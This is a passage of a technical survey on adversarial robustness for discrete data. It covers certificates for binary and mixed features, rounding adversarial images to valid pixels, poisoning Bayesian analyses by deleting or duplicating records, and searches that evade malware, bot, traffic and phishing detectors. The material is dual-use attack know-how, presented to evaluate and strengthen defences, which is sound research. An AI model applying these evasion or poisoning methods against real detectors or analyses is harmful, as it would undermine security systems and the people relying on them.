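For binary features, the noise can flip bits. Earlier methods flipped every bit with the same probability, which works badly when most bits are 0. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) describe a network of 2,810 items in which each bit records whether two items are linked, and the average item has six links. Flipping 1% of the bits adds about 28 false links per item. They instead turn 0s into 1s with a small probability $p_+$ and 1s into 0s with a larger probability $p_-$.

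Suppose $p_+=0.01$, $p_-=0.6$, and 90% of the noisy copies get the right label. An attacker changes one bit from 0 to 1. Before the attack, that bit was 0 in 99% of the noisy copies; now it is 0 in only 60%. In the worst case, all the correct votes came from copies where the bit was 0, and their share falls to

$$0.9\times\frac{0.6}{0.99}\approx 54.5\%.$$

That is still a majority, so the label is safe. After two such additions, the guaranteed share is 33%, and the certificate fails. By the same calculation, the label stays certified for up to three deletions, because the noise already deletes many 1s and the model has to classify inputs without them.

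In general, the attacker adds $r_a$ ones and deletes $r_d$. Bojchevski and colleagues group the noisy copies by $q$, the number of these attacked positions where the noise flipped the original bit. A copy $z$ in group $q$ is more likely to come from the clean input $x$ than from the attacked input $\tilde{x}$ by the factor

$$\frac{(\alpha\beta)^{q}}{\alpha^{r_d}\,\beta^{r_a}},\qquad\text{where}\quad \alpha=\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\quad\text{and}\quad \beta=\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}.$$

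In the worst case, the correct votes are in the groups where this factor is largest, because the attack makes those copies rarest. There are only $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, however many features the input has.

On a standard graph dataset, equal flip probabilities of 0.1 certified about two additions or two deletions per item on average. With unequal probabilities of 0.01 and 0.6, the averages rose to 3.4 additions and 10 deletions. A version for features with more than two values certified 54% of ImageNet photographs against any change to one pixel value, and 18% against changes to seven. It matched an older certificate's results but cut the final calculation from four days to 2.5 milliseconds. These guarantees hold with high probability, because the vote shares come from random samples. They also ignore the order of pixel values, so a change from 100 to 101 counts the same as one from 100 to 255.

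Many real inputs mix binary or category features with numerical ones, and separate certificates for the two parts do not simply add up. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ covers the numerical features, a vote share $p$ certifies an L2 radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A 90% share gives $1.28\sigma$. But if the attacker also adds one bit as in the example above, the guaranteed share drops to 54.5% before any numerical change, and the certified radius shrinks to about $0.37\sigma$. Both parts draw on the same voting margin.

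Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, calculate the exact worst case for both kinds of change together, and their formula gives the $0.37\sigma$ above. They tested the method on a linear model that predicts income from census records. It certified over 30% of records up to a radius of 1.9 standard deviations with no category changed, but none beyond 0.75 with two categories changed.

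### A certificate for network traffic

Network traffic records contain both counts and yes/no flags, and the certificate in Li (2026), *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, shows how differently the same radius applies to the two. Li's detectors are language models that read each traffic record as text and classify it as part of an attack or not. Li adds Gaussian noise only to features that a remote attacker controls directly, such as packet counts, ports and TCP flags (bits that tell the receiver how to handle a packet). At a radius of 0.05, the method certified between 68% and 100% of test records on two datasets, compared with 14% to 57% without noise during training.

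Li scales counts by their range, so adding or removing one packet changes the scaled value by at most 0.0001. The noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.25, equivalent to at least 2,500 packets, so rounding to whole packets hardly matters. An attacker with a budget of 0.15, the largest radius in Li's main comparison, can change a single count by 1,500 packets or more, so the certificate covers substantial changes to counts.

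A flag is either 0 or 1, so flipping it changes it by 1. A budget of 0.15 cannot move it even to the rounding threshold at 0.5. Li concludes that the certificate is conservative for flags, meaning their true robustness is at least as strong as stated. This is correct within the radius, but only because every valid input there has the same flags as the original. The certificate does not cover inputs in which an attacker has flipped a flag.

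This is an unrealistic limit on an attacker. Li lists TCP flags among the features that attackers can set precisely, and the smallest change to a flag is a complete flip. A certificate could reasonably exclude the flips that would break the connection, but here the scaling excludes every flip, including any that have no downside for the attacker. The L-infinity budgets in Li's threat model, which go up to 0.30, also exclude every flip.

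A larger radius could cover flips, but most of Li's settings cannot cover even one, which has an L2 norm of 1. Each certificate uses 200 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 200 votes agree, the lower bound on the true share is only $0.001^{1/200}\approx 96.6\%$, which gives a radius of $1.83\sigma$. That is 0.46 for $\sigma=0.25$ and 0.91 for $\sigma=0.5$, both too small to cover one flip. With $\sigma=1$, the median radius for one model and dataset was 1.83, enough to cover three flips, which have an L2 norm of $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$. For another model and dataset, it was 0.96, slightly too small to cover one flip.

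Even these figures depend on how Li scaled the flags. The certificate's derivation treats them as 0 or 1, but Li reports standardising the features for the experiments, which normally means dividing each by its standard deviation. A 0/1 feature has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so a flip would then measure at least 2, which is more than any median radius in the study.

Li leaves a certificate with discrete noise to future work. Delattre and colleagues' method is one candidate, but an evaluator could also test every combination of flags. One of Li's datasets has five controllable flags, which allow 32 combinations. The evaluator could fix each combination in turn, add noise only to the other features, and certify the result. If all 32 votes gave the same label with a radius of at least 0.15, no choice of flags combined with a numerical change within that radius could alter the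 label. This would take 6,400 model runs per record instead of 200. The chance of a false certificate could also rise from 0.1% to as much as 3.2% unless the evaluator used a stricter confidence level for each vote.

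## How can an attacker round without losing the attack?

Where no certificate covers the grid, an evaluator has to rely on attacks, and each attack has to end at a valid input. A pixel value of 100.3 can be rounded to 100 or 101, and every other fractional value offers the same kind of choice, so an attacked input with $n$ fractional values has $2^n$ rounded versions. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, that number has more than 80,000 digits. Rounding to the nearest value picks the version closest to the attack's output, regardless of how each choice affects the model's answer, so another version may still fool the model when this one doesn't.

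### Choosing each direction by its effect

Bonnet and colleagues look for a version that fools the model with as little distortion as possible. Let $u_j$ be the change that the attack made to value $j$, in steps, and let $q_j$ be the further change that takes $u_j$ to the whole number just below or just above it. Let $h$ be the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the wrong label that the attack was heading for, so the model errs when $h$ is negative. If $g_j$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to value $j$ at the attacked image, then

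$$h(x+u+q) \approx h(x+u) + \sum_j g_j q_j.$$

Bonnet and colleagues choose the $q_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_j (u_j+q_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_j g_j q_j.$$

The first sum is the squared L2 distortion of the rounded image, and the second is the predicted change in $h$. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much distortion the attacker accepts for a given fall in $h$. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can decide every value separately. The rule is to round up if

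$$1 - 2\lceil u_j\rceil \ge \lambda g_j$$

and down otherwise, where $\lceil u_j\rceil$ is the whole number just above $u_j$.

Suppose the attack raised a pixel by 0.3. Rounding this change up to 1 adds 1 to the squared distortion compared with rounding it down to 0, so the rule rounds up only if a full step lowers $h$ by at least $1/\lambda$. For a change of 2.3, rounding to 3 instead of 2 adds 9 − 4 = 5, so the extra step has to lower $h$ by at least $5/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, every change of less than a step is rounded to zero. At very large values of $\lambda$, only the sign of $g_j$ determines the direction of rounding.

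For about a quarter of the values in their tests, one direction was better for both distortion and $h$. Each remaining value switches direction at its own $\lambda$, which is the extra squared distortion divided by the predicted fall in $h$. Bonnet and colleagues sort the values by this ratio and use a binary search to find the smallest $\lambda$ at which the rounded image fools the network. The procedure needs one gradient, which takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, and at most 18 further runs on a photograph.

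### How much of the attack survives

The rule recovered almost all of the effectiveness that the attacks had lost to ordinary rounding. On ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the L2 version of PGD and repeated FGSM needed only slightly more distortion than they had with real-valued pixels. The rule preserved their success rates on ResNet-50, and preserved or improved them on the adversarially trained ResNet-50R.

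This rounding made plain FGSM more successful. With a root-mean-square change of 0.4 steps, FGSM fooled ResNet-18 about 10 percentage points more often than before any rounding. On ResNet-50, it had needed changes of more than a full step to reach 90% success, but with this rounding it passed 90% at 0.5 steps. The rounding computes a new gradient at the attacked image and uses it to cancel FGSM's less useful changes, so it works as an extra iteration of the attack.

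The weak point is the linear approximation, which was often poor on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but much better on ResNet-50R, possibly because that network's gradients are small. Bonnet and colleagues therefore use the approximation only to rank the pixels, and they test each $\lambda$ by running the real network. They considered skipping those runs and instead requiring the predicted $h$ to fall below some safety margin, but found it hard to choose a reliable margin. Their binary search still assumes that if one value of $\lambda$ works, larger ones do too. That can be false when the approximation is poor, and the search may then miss a solution with less distortion.

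A failure of this method is also weak evidence about the rest of the admissible set. The search considers only the two whole numbers next to one attack's output at each pixel, and it tests at most 18 of the possible combinations.

### Random rounding and repairs

An attacker can also round at random, going up with a probability equal to the fractional part. A change of 0.3 then becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The average is still 0.3, so on a linear model the attack keeps its full effect on average, and the rounding doesn't require a gradient. But the average squared change rises from 0.09 to 0.3.

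The linear model with bell-curve weights, used earlier to estimate the damage from rounding, allows a comparison of the three rules. The two attack sizes below are the averages that Carlini and Wagner report on photographs, for any wrong label (0.16 steps) and for one chosen at random (0.47 steps):

| Rounding rule | Effect kept, 0.16 steps | L2 norm, relative to before | Effect kept, 0.47 steps | L2 norm, relative to before |
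|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest value | 4% | 0.26 times | 97% | 1.15 times |
| Random | 100% on average | 2.23 times | 100% on average | 1.32 times |
| Smallest $\lambda$ that works | 100% | 1.69 times | 100% | 1.17 times |

In this model, nearest-value rounding keeps the most useful pixel changes, but too few of them. At 0.16 steps, the loss-aware rule restores the full effect by lowering the threshold for keeping a change from half a step to about 0.29 steps.

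The remaining increase in distortion comes from the grid itself. No valid adversarial image has noticeably less distortion on this model, so an attacker whose L2 budget is only 1.5 times the real-valued minimum fails at 0.16 steps, whatever the rounding rule. The increase is much smaller at 0.47 steps.

Repeated random draws help most when there are few features. In the linear example with 100 features, where nearest-value rounding failed at an L2 budget of 6, one random rounding of the 0.3 changes succeeds within the budget about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten draws succeeds 99% of the time. In a photograph, the random choices largely average out over hundreds of thousands of values. If the attack stopped right at the decision boundary, about half the draws cross it. But all the draws have nearly the same distortion, so more draws would not produce an image much closer to the original.

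Carlini and Wagner's repair rounds each pixel to the nearest whole number, then changes one pixel value at a time. Because it tests actual changes on the grid, it can correct mistakes that a linear approximation would make, and it can move a pixel beyond the two neighbouring whole numbers. The amount of computation depends on how the search picks each pixel, which their paper does not specify. Trying every one-step change to a photograph would take 536,406 runs of the network for a single repair. Using the gradient to choose likely candidates would take far fewer.

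A few changes should be enough to repair a rounded attack of 16 steps per pixel on a handwritten digit. For an attack of 0.16 steps per pixel on a photograph, the repair may have to rebuild most of the attack in whole steps.

### Rounding by the sign of the gradient

DMS ("Do More Steps") is a simpler method from Zhu and colleagues. Its first stage rounds each fractional pixel up or down according to the sign of the gradient, which is the same as using a very large $\lambda$. If the attack still fails, a second stage uses integrated gradients to estimate which pixels would matter most if their values rose by one. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path between two images. The second stage raises the top 20% of values by one step, then repeats the calculation for decreases and lowers the top 20% by one step.

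Zhu and colleagues compared this with the usual conversions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The gains were largest for the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Network | Nearest value | Always down | Always up | First stage of DMS | Full DMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| VGG16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

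The sign of the gradient accounts for nearly all the improvement, and the second stage adds between one and three points. Attacks that make larger changes had less room to improve. On Inception v3, success rose from 96% to 100% for PGD and from 86% to 100% for repeated FGSM.

These success rates are not for a fixed distortion budget, because the algorithm keeps pixels between 0 and 255 but does not bring the image back within the attack's original budget. Following the sign of the gradient can turn even a change of 0.05 into a full step. When Bonnet and colleagues applied the same extreme setting to FGSM on ResNet-18, the root-mean-square change was typically about 0.7 steps, because roughly half the pixels moved by a full step and the rest returned to their original values. The second stage of DMS can move up to 40% of the values by one step. Moving 40% would by itself produce a root-mean-square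 change of about 0.63 steps, four times the average for Carlini–Wagner attacks on photographs that accept any wrong label. The table shows that valid adversarial images exist near the originals, but an evaluator with an L2 budget would have to measure each image's distortion before counting it as a success.

DMS helped much less when Zhu and colleagues made the images on one network and used them against another. It beat the usual conversions in about 99% of comparisons, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The gradient comes from the first network rather than the one under attack. Rounding had also barely weakened these attacks, as the three usual conversions gave almost the same success rates.

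### Rounding in every iteration

An attack that rounds only at the end has no iterations left to correct the damage from rounding. Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), an L2 attack that Bonnet and colleagues tested, can round in every iteration. It moves along the gradient, rescales the total change to a planned length, and rounds to the nearest valid image. If the model misclassifies that image, DDN reduces the planned length by 5% for the next iteration. Otherwise, it increases the length by 5%.

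Nearest-value rounding interferes with this plan. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, rounding removes almost half the length of a change of 0.2 steps, far more than an adjustment of 5%. With 100 gradients per attack, DDN did worse on ResNet-50 than the Carlini–Wagner attack, PGD and even repeated FGSM, which all used loss-aware rounding at the end.

Bonnet and colleagues tried two other versions of DDN. One applied their rounding rule only once, at the end. The other applied it in every iteration and chose $\lambda$ so that the rounded change had the planned length. Both beat the original, and rounding in every iteration worked best. They think this is because later iterations make up for earlier rounding errors. Zhang and colleagues' boundary attack had also benefited from rounding throughout, but the DDN results show that the benefit depends on the rounding rule.

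An attacker with a fixed L2 budget can also choose $\lambda$ by length, taking the largest value that keeps the rounded image within the budget. The limit matters because an image may need more distortion to stay adversarial after rounding, as Bonnet and colleagues' four images on ResNet-50 did. Under L-infinity, the attacker only needs to round the budget down to a whole number of steps before the attack, because rounding a pixel either way then stays within the budget.

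### What rounding costs when the data are whole records

Attackers face the same problem when they tamper with a training set by deleting or duplicating records, since they cannot delete 0.4 of a record. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) studies such attacks on Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analyst combines prior assumptions with data to obtain a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is. The attacker gives record $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 0 if the record is deleted, 1 if it is unchanged and 2 if it appears twice. The budget $B$ limits the total number of deletions and extra copies. The attacker tries to minimise $F(w)$, the squared distance between the posterior and a target. In the simplest case, this is the squared difference between a posterior average and the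 value the attacker wants.

One approach, a rounded relaxation, allows fractional weights, minimises $F$ by gradient descent, and then rounds to the nearest whole-number weights within the budget. The rounding can erase an attack, as it does with pixels. With a budget of 2, the relaxation might lower the weights of five records from 1 to 0.6. That uses the whole budget, but all five weights round back to 1.

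Naveiro and colleagues bound the damage. If $w$ is the fractional solution and $\hat w$ the rounded one, then

$$F(\hat w)-F(w)\le \nabla F(w)^{\top}(\hat w-w)+\frac{\xi}{2}\,\|\hat w-w\|_2^2.$$

The left side is how much worse the attack becomes. The first term on the right is the change estimated from the gradient, which is negative if rounding moves the weights in a useful direction. The second term allows for curvature. The constant $\xi$ is the largest curvature of $F$ anywhere in the allowed region, so the gradient cannot change by more than $\xi$ times the distance moved. The squared norm is the sum of the squared rounding errors. If $m$ weights are fractional and each moves by at most a half, this sum is at most $m/4$ and the second term is at most $\xi m/8$. A tight budget can force larger moves. For example, if three records have a weight of 0.4 and the budget is 2, only two can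 go to 0, and the third has to go up to 1, a move of 0.6.

The same inequality helps explain the results for images, at least where $h$ is smooth. Nearest-value rounding minimizes the second term without accounting for the first. This makes sense at a minimum where the gradient is zero, because the first term vanishes there. An attack that stops at a decision boundary is usually not at such a minimum, so the first term can determine whether the attack survives rounding. Bonnet and colleagues' rule is based on the first term, and it can fail when the curvature in the second is large.

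If $w$ is the best fractional solution, the right side also limits how much worse $\hat w$ can be than the best whole-number attack, because no whole-number attack can beat the fractional optimum. Gradient descent can reliably approach that optimum when $F$ is convex, because a convex function has no separate valleys to get stuck in. The objective is convex in an earlier paper by Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, but not generally in the newer paper. The attacker also rarely knows $\xi$, so the inequality shows what makes rounding weaken the attack but usually doesn't give a usable numerical limit.

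Both papers compare rounded relaxations with methods that add or delete one whole record at a time and recompute the gradient after each change. Carreau and colleagues tried to move the slope of a simulated regression from about 0.3 to zero by changing some of its 100 records. With budgets of 30 to 40 changes, the best relaxation and the best whole-step method, both of which used curvature as well as the gradient, did about equally well. Beyond 40, the relaxations got worse but that whole-step method did not. This decline must be a failure of the method, because an attacker allowed 50 changes can stop at 40. Carreau and colleagues think rounding probably caused it.

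Relaxations can work better than repeated whole steps on real data. Naveiro and colleagues attacked an analysis of 152 soil samples in which frequent flooding was associated with more zinc. They tried to bring the estimated effect from 0.42 to zero by deleting samples. The relaxations came close with 20 deletions, while the whole-step method needed 30. A one-shot method that chose every deletion from a single gradient still fell short with 40. At larger budgets, the relaxations sometimes overshot zero, which Naveiro and colleagues attribute to the final rounding. On simulated data, relaxations and repeated whole steps reached similar values of $F$, so neither approach is better in general.

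An attacker can also allow for rounding by aiming beyond the point where the decision changes. In another test, a regulator orders work on a house if the expected health cost of radon, a radioactive gas, exceeds the $2,000 cost of the work. With the original data, the expected health cost was about $2,188. Naveiro and colleagues aimed for $1,950, which left a margin of $50, and deleted seven of the 919 homes in the survey. After rounding, the attack lowered the figure only to $1,976, but this was still below $2,000, so the decision was reversed. Carlini and Wagner's setting $\kappa$ can provide a similar margin for images, though a larger margin normally requires a larger change to the image.

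## How can an attacker search the grid directly?

An attacker who deletes or duplicates one record at a time doesn't need to round the result. The same approach works for any model with whole-number inputs. If the search moves only between valid inputs and stays within the budget, every successful input is one the attacker could submit. Choosing the moves is difficult because a gradient describes very small changes, while the attacker has to change inputs by at least one whole unit.

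### Moving one feature at a time

The simplest method uses the gradient only to rank whole steps. Suppose the model answers correctly as long as its score $f(x)$ is at least zero, and feature $i$ has a step of size $s_i$. One step in the harmful direction should lower the score by about

$$s_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The attacker takes the step with the largest predicted drop, runs the model on the new input, and recomputes the gradient if the model still classifies it correctly. Without gradients, the attacker can try moving each feature one step up or down and keep the best change, which takes up to $2n$ model runs per move for $n$ features. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) lists eight earlier attacks on text, malware and other discrete data, five of which search this way, one change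 at a time.

On a linear model, this search is optimal if all steps count equally and the features have no limits. If the most useful step lowers the score by $m$, then $D$ steps can lower it by at most $Dm$, and the search achieves this by moving the same feature $D$ times. The search is still optimal if each feature has a separate limit, because when one feature reaches its limit, the search moves on to the next most useful one.

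The search can be suboptimal when steps use different amounts of the attacker's budget. Suppose the score has to fall by 4. A step in feature A lowers it by 3 and uses 2 units of budget, and a step in feature B lowers it by 4 and uses 3 units. A search that ranks steps by reduction per unit takes two steps in A and uses 4 units, when a single step in B would have used 3. Steps also use unequal amounts of an L2 budget, because the first step in a feature adds 1 to the squared norm, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. In the linear example with 100 features, 31 steps in one feature have an L2 norm of 31, while one step in each of 31 features has a norm of about 5.6.

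### When no single step helps

Suppose a malware detector reads two yes/no features, $a$ and $b$, and flags a program as long as the score

$$f(a,b) = 1-2ab$$

is at least zero. The program starts at $(0,0)$ with a score of 1. The derivatives are $-2b$ and $-2a$, which are both zero there, so the gradient gives no direction. Trying the real flips doesn't help either, because the score is still 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Yet flipping both features lowers it to −1, and the program escapes detection.

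A search over pairs finds this change. If the detector has 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs to try, and if it has 1,000, there are 499,500. A pair search can likewise miss a harmful change that needs three flips.

Random search can also find the pair, but flipping two random features out of 100 succeeds only once in 4,950 tries on average, and 1,000 tries have an 82% chance of missing it. Flipping more features at once improves the odds. If the budget allows ten flips and the other 98 features have no effect, flipping ten at random succeeds once in 110 tries on average. The attacker can then undo the unnecessary flips one by one.

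### Learning from random changes

Bu and colleagues designed the Derivative-Free Attack (DFA), a random search guided by its earlier tries. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and it changes pixels by whole numbers within an L-infinity limit. To cause any wrong label, it tries to raise the second-highest probability until the label changes. To cause a particular label, it raises that label's probability.

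DFA keeps five candidate changes and treats the best two as good and the other three as bad. To make a new candidate, it copies a good one and picks a few pixel values at random (ten for a photograph). For each value, it checks whether more of the bad candidates lie above or below the good one, and narrows the allowed range on that side to exclude them. It then draws a random whole number from the remaining range. Each round produces three new candidates, and DFA keeps the best five of the old and new ones.

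Bu and colleagues compared DFA with other black-box attacks on Inception v3, using 100 photographs and a budget of 10 steps:

| Attack | Any wrong label, before conversion to a valid image | Any wrong label, after | Chosen label, after | Average queries for any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 99% | 96% | 4,746 |
| GenAttack | 100% | 93% | 84% | 4,008 |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 77% | 47% | 4,741 |
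| AutoZOOM | 100% | 57% | 43% | 2,224 |
| Bandits | 100% | 12% | not tested | 4,595 |
| ZOO | 89% | 5% | 5% | 85,368 |

AutoZOOM and Bandits, like ZOO and NES-PGD, estimate gradients from the model's outputs. ZOO and AutoZOOM had a looser L2 budget. The query counts also favour the competing attacks over DFA, because their counts stop once a real-valued image succeeds, while DFA's stop only once a valid integer image does.

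DFA's advantage comes from never having to round, since most of the other attacks did at least as well before rounding. An attacker can also get this advantage while using the model's gradients. BIM does this by moving in whole steps, and it succeeded on 100% of the photographs when any wrong label counted and 99% when the attacker chose the label.

Search without derivatives is more useful when a defence disrupts gradients. With a budget of 32 steps, DFA fooled the winning defence from a 2017 competition on all 100 photographs. Against an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits, it succeeded on only 21 of 200 images, the same 21 as the best white-box attack on the public leaderboard. The agreement between two such different attacks suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the other 179 images are safe.

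### Finding the cheapest change

Kulynych and colleagues treat the attack as a search for the lowest-cost path through a graph. Each node is a valid input, and each edge is a change the attacker can make, with an assigned cost. Uniform-cost search examines inputs in order of their total cost from the starting input, so the first adversarial input it finds has the lowest cost. But it may have to examine a huge number of other inputs first.

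A* search reduces this work by also estimating the remaining cost. At each step, it examines the input with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the result still has the lowest possible cost, because every unexamined route has at least as high a cost as the one found.

Kulynych and colleagues get such an estimate from the attack over real numbers. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest harmful real-valued input, $x^*$ any harmful valid input, and $C(x,x^*)$ the cost of the cheapest route to it. If each edge costs the distance between its two inputs, then

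$$r(x)\le \|x-x^*\|\le C(x,x^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $x^*$ is one of the real-valued inputs, and the second because no route is shorter than a straight line. For a linear model, $r(x)$ is easy to compute. With L1 costs, it is the score divided by the largest weight.

The guarantee covers only the changes and costs in the graph. It also requires a true lower bound on the remaining cost, which takes a lot of computation for most non-linear models. Treating the model as linear near each input gives an estimate with less computation, but the estimate can be too high, so the guarantee no longer holds. In one test on a non-linear model, A* with this estimate still found the lowest-cost change every time.

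Even a good lower bound does not always make A* fast. In the linear example with 100 features, the bound at the start is 30 steps, one fewer than the attacker needs. Every input reachable in up to 30 helpful steps has an estimated total of 30, so A* has to examine all of them, more than $10^{25}$ inputs, before it accepts a 31-step change. The one-feature-at-a-time search solves the same problem in 31 moves. A* can match it by rounding the bound up to 31 and choosing the input nearest the boundary when estimated totals are equal.

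Kulynych and colleagues tested their method on a linear detector of automated Twitter accounts. They divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges, and one change moved a feature to the next range or switched a posting app on or off. For the 41 test accounts that the detector flagged as bots, the smallest evasion took 2.2 changes on average. Its size was up to 26 times the distance to the boundary over real numbers, so for some accounts that distance greatly understated the robustness on the grid.

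A* examined up to 32 times fewer inputs than uniform-cost search. Multiplying the estimate by 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude, but it guarantees only that the change found costs at most five times the minimum. Every change it found still had the minimum cost, as did every change found by a search that kept only the single best input at each move, although that search offers no guarantee.

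The researchers had to use this simpler search in a second application, where they added dummy packets to web traffic to hide which site a user was visiting. The classifier's features did not allow a simple lower bound on the number of packets. The search hid all 577 recordings with an average of 12 dummy packets, compared with up to 3,000 for existing defences, but 12 may not be the minimum.

### Why decision trees pose the same problem

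Many security systems use tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. In the trees that *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes, each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, and each path ends in a leaf with a fixed output. The ensemble's output can therefore change only when a feature crosses a threshold. This gives it flat steps like those of a model that rounds its input, but a tree ensemble has no smooth network from which an attacker could compute a straight-through gradient.

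Estimating the slope from the model's outputs does not help here either. ZOO compares the loss at two nearby inputs that differ only in feature $j$:

$$\hat g_j=\frac{L(x+\delta e_j)-L(x)}{\delta},$$

where $e_j$ changes feature $j$ alone. Suppose a tree separates connections with fewer than 9.5 packets from the rest, and the input has 8. With $\delta = 0.01$ the estimated slope is zero, and even a whole step, to 9 packets, changes nothing. The attacker has to try 10.

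Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search over leaves instead. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the model gives the same answer to all inputs that reach the same combination of leaves. The attack starts from an input that already fools the model and moves closer to the original by changing the leaf in one tree at a time. A single change of leaf can change several features at once. For example, the score $1-2ab$ is a small tree that splits on $a$ and then on $b$, and moving from $a=b=0$ to the leaf for $a=b=1$ flips both features.

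On handwritten digits, moving one feature at a time got stuck at an average L2 distance of 0.229, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, while the leaf search reached 0.108. An exact solver can find the smallest change, but the problem is NP-complete, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. For an ensemble with 200 trees per digit, these are the average L-infinity changes that each method needed:

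| Method | Average change |
|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0.014 |
| Leaf search | 0.029 |
| Cube (random changes to a few features) | 0.056 |
| HopSkipJump (uses only the predicted label) | 0.117 |
| SignOPT (uses only the predicted label) | 0.195 |

SignOPT would make this model look about 14 times as robust as it is. The leaf search took 0.24 seconds per image and the exact solver 375 seconds.

These distances are over real numbers, but the leaf search is easy to adapt to a grid. Each combination of leaves allows a separate range of values for every feature, so the attacker can take the nearest valid value in each range and discard any combination where a range contains no valid value.

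### ZOO and Square Attack on security data

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found how much the choice of attack can affect a tree ensemble's measured robustness. They summarise accuracy under attack in a robustness index, which averages it over budgets from zero to $\varepsilon_{\max}$:

$$RI=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

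They approximated the integral with ten L-infinity budgets, up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. One of their models was XGBoost, a widely used kind of tree ensemble, which they tested on one dataset of phishing websites and three of network traffic:

| Data | Features | Clean accuracy | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 48 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
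| UNSW-NB15 traffic | 43 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | 10 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic | 83 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Square Attack makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that raise the loss, so it doesn't need a gradient. It used 150 queries per record. ZOO used 20 queries for each feature plus another 20, or 980 for a phishing record at each budget. Both attacks ran on 300 test records per dataset, and HopSkipJump ran on 120. Across five random seeds, the average difference between ZOO and Square Attack was between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset.

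Giving ZOO more queries helped little on the phishing data. When Rajhans and Khawarev raised its iterations from 20 to 200, XGBoost's index did not change, and the index of a random forest, another kind of tree ensemble, fell only from 0.843 to 0.820. A random forest's output is also flat between splits, but the researchers think averaging its trees makes the decision boundary smoother.

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, had found a similar difference on network traffic, where against XGBoost ZOO succeeded on 22% of attempts and HopSkipJump on 98%. Flat outputs cannot be the whole explanation, because ZOO succeeded on only 2% of attempts against a neural network that FGSM fooled 99% of the time, and on more than 99% against a single decision tree. The attacks also had different limits on how much they could change the input.

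The low scores under Square Attack do not establish that valid inputs fool XGBoost, because, as Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge, none of their attacks checked whether the changed records were possible. As with Li's traffic flags, flipping a yes/no feature changes it by at least 2 standard deviations. The smallest change to a feature with three evenly spaced values is at least 1 standard deviation. Both are far beyond the budget of 0.3. The researchers say the 48 phishing features have two or three values each, but they also mention some with a wide range. If every feature had only two or three values, no valid change would fit within the budget and the correct index for valid inputs would be 0.981. ZOO's score would then be almost exactly right, and Square Attack's would reflect only inputs that nobody could submit.

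The comparison shows that ZOO misses many harmful real-valued inputs. The number of valid inputs it misses is unknown and probably differs between datasets, since the same budget may allow many whole steps in a packet or byte count.

### Queries and failed searches

A failed search shows only that the inputs it tried are harmless. For a photograph with a budget of 10 steps, DFA tries a few thousand of up to $21^{268{,}203}$ admissible images. Extra queries make a failure more informative only if the search could reach the harmful inputs. A search that stops when no single flip helps will miss the pair in the two-feature example, however many queries remain.

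Like exhaustive enumeration, an exact search that covers the whole graph and finds no evasion proves that none exists in that graph. In another test on the Twitter detector, Kulynych and colleagues assumed that the attacker could only buy tweets and replies at $2 each and likes and retweets at $0.025 each. These four features, with 20 ranges each, allow at most 160,000 combinations, few enough to search completely. An evasion existed for 70% of the accounts, at an average minimum cost of $35.70. The other 30% were robust against this attacker, though not against one who could also change other features.

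A* gives a partial proof even if it runs out of time, provided its estimates are true lower bounds. If the lowest total among the unexamined inputs is 7 when the search stops, no harmful input in the graph has a total below 7.

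## What happens with binary, count and category features?

For most discrete inputs other than photographs, a single step is a real change. One flipped bit can mean that an app now requests permission to read the user's text messages, and adding 1 to a count can mean one more purchase. One test on the Twitter detector gave every step a price in dollars. Photographs can be attacked without such a price, because a change of one grey level is invisible and an attacker can make it in every pixel at once. Categories such as marital status have no steps at all, because their values have no order. Attacks on binary, count and category features can also fail for reasons unrelated to rounding, for example because the new values contradict each other.

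### What a budget of 0.3 allows

When developers rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, the same L-infinity budget allows very different changes:

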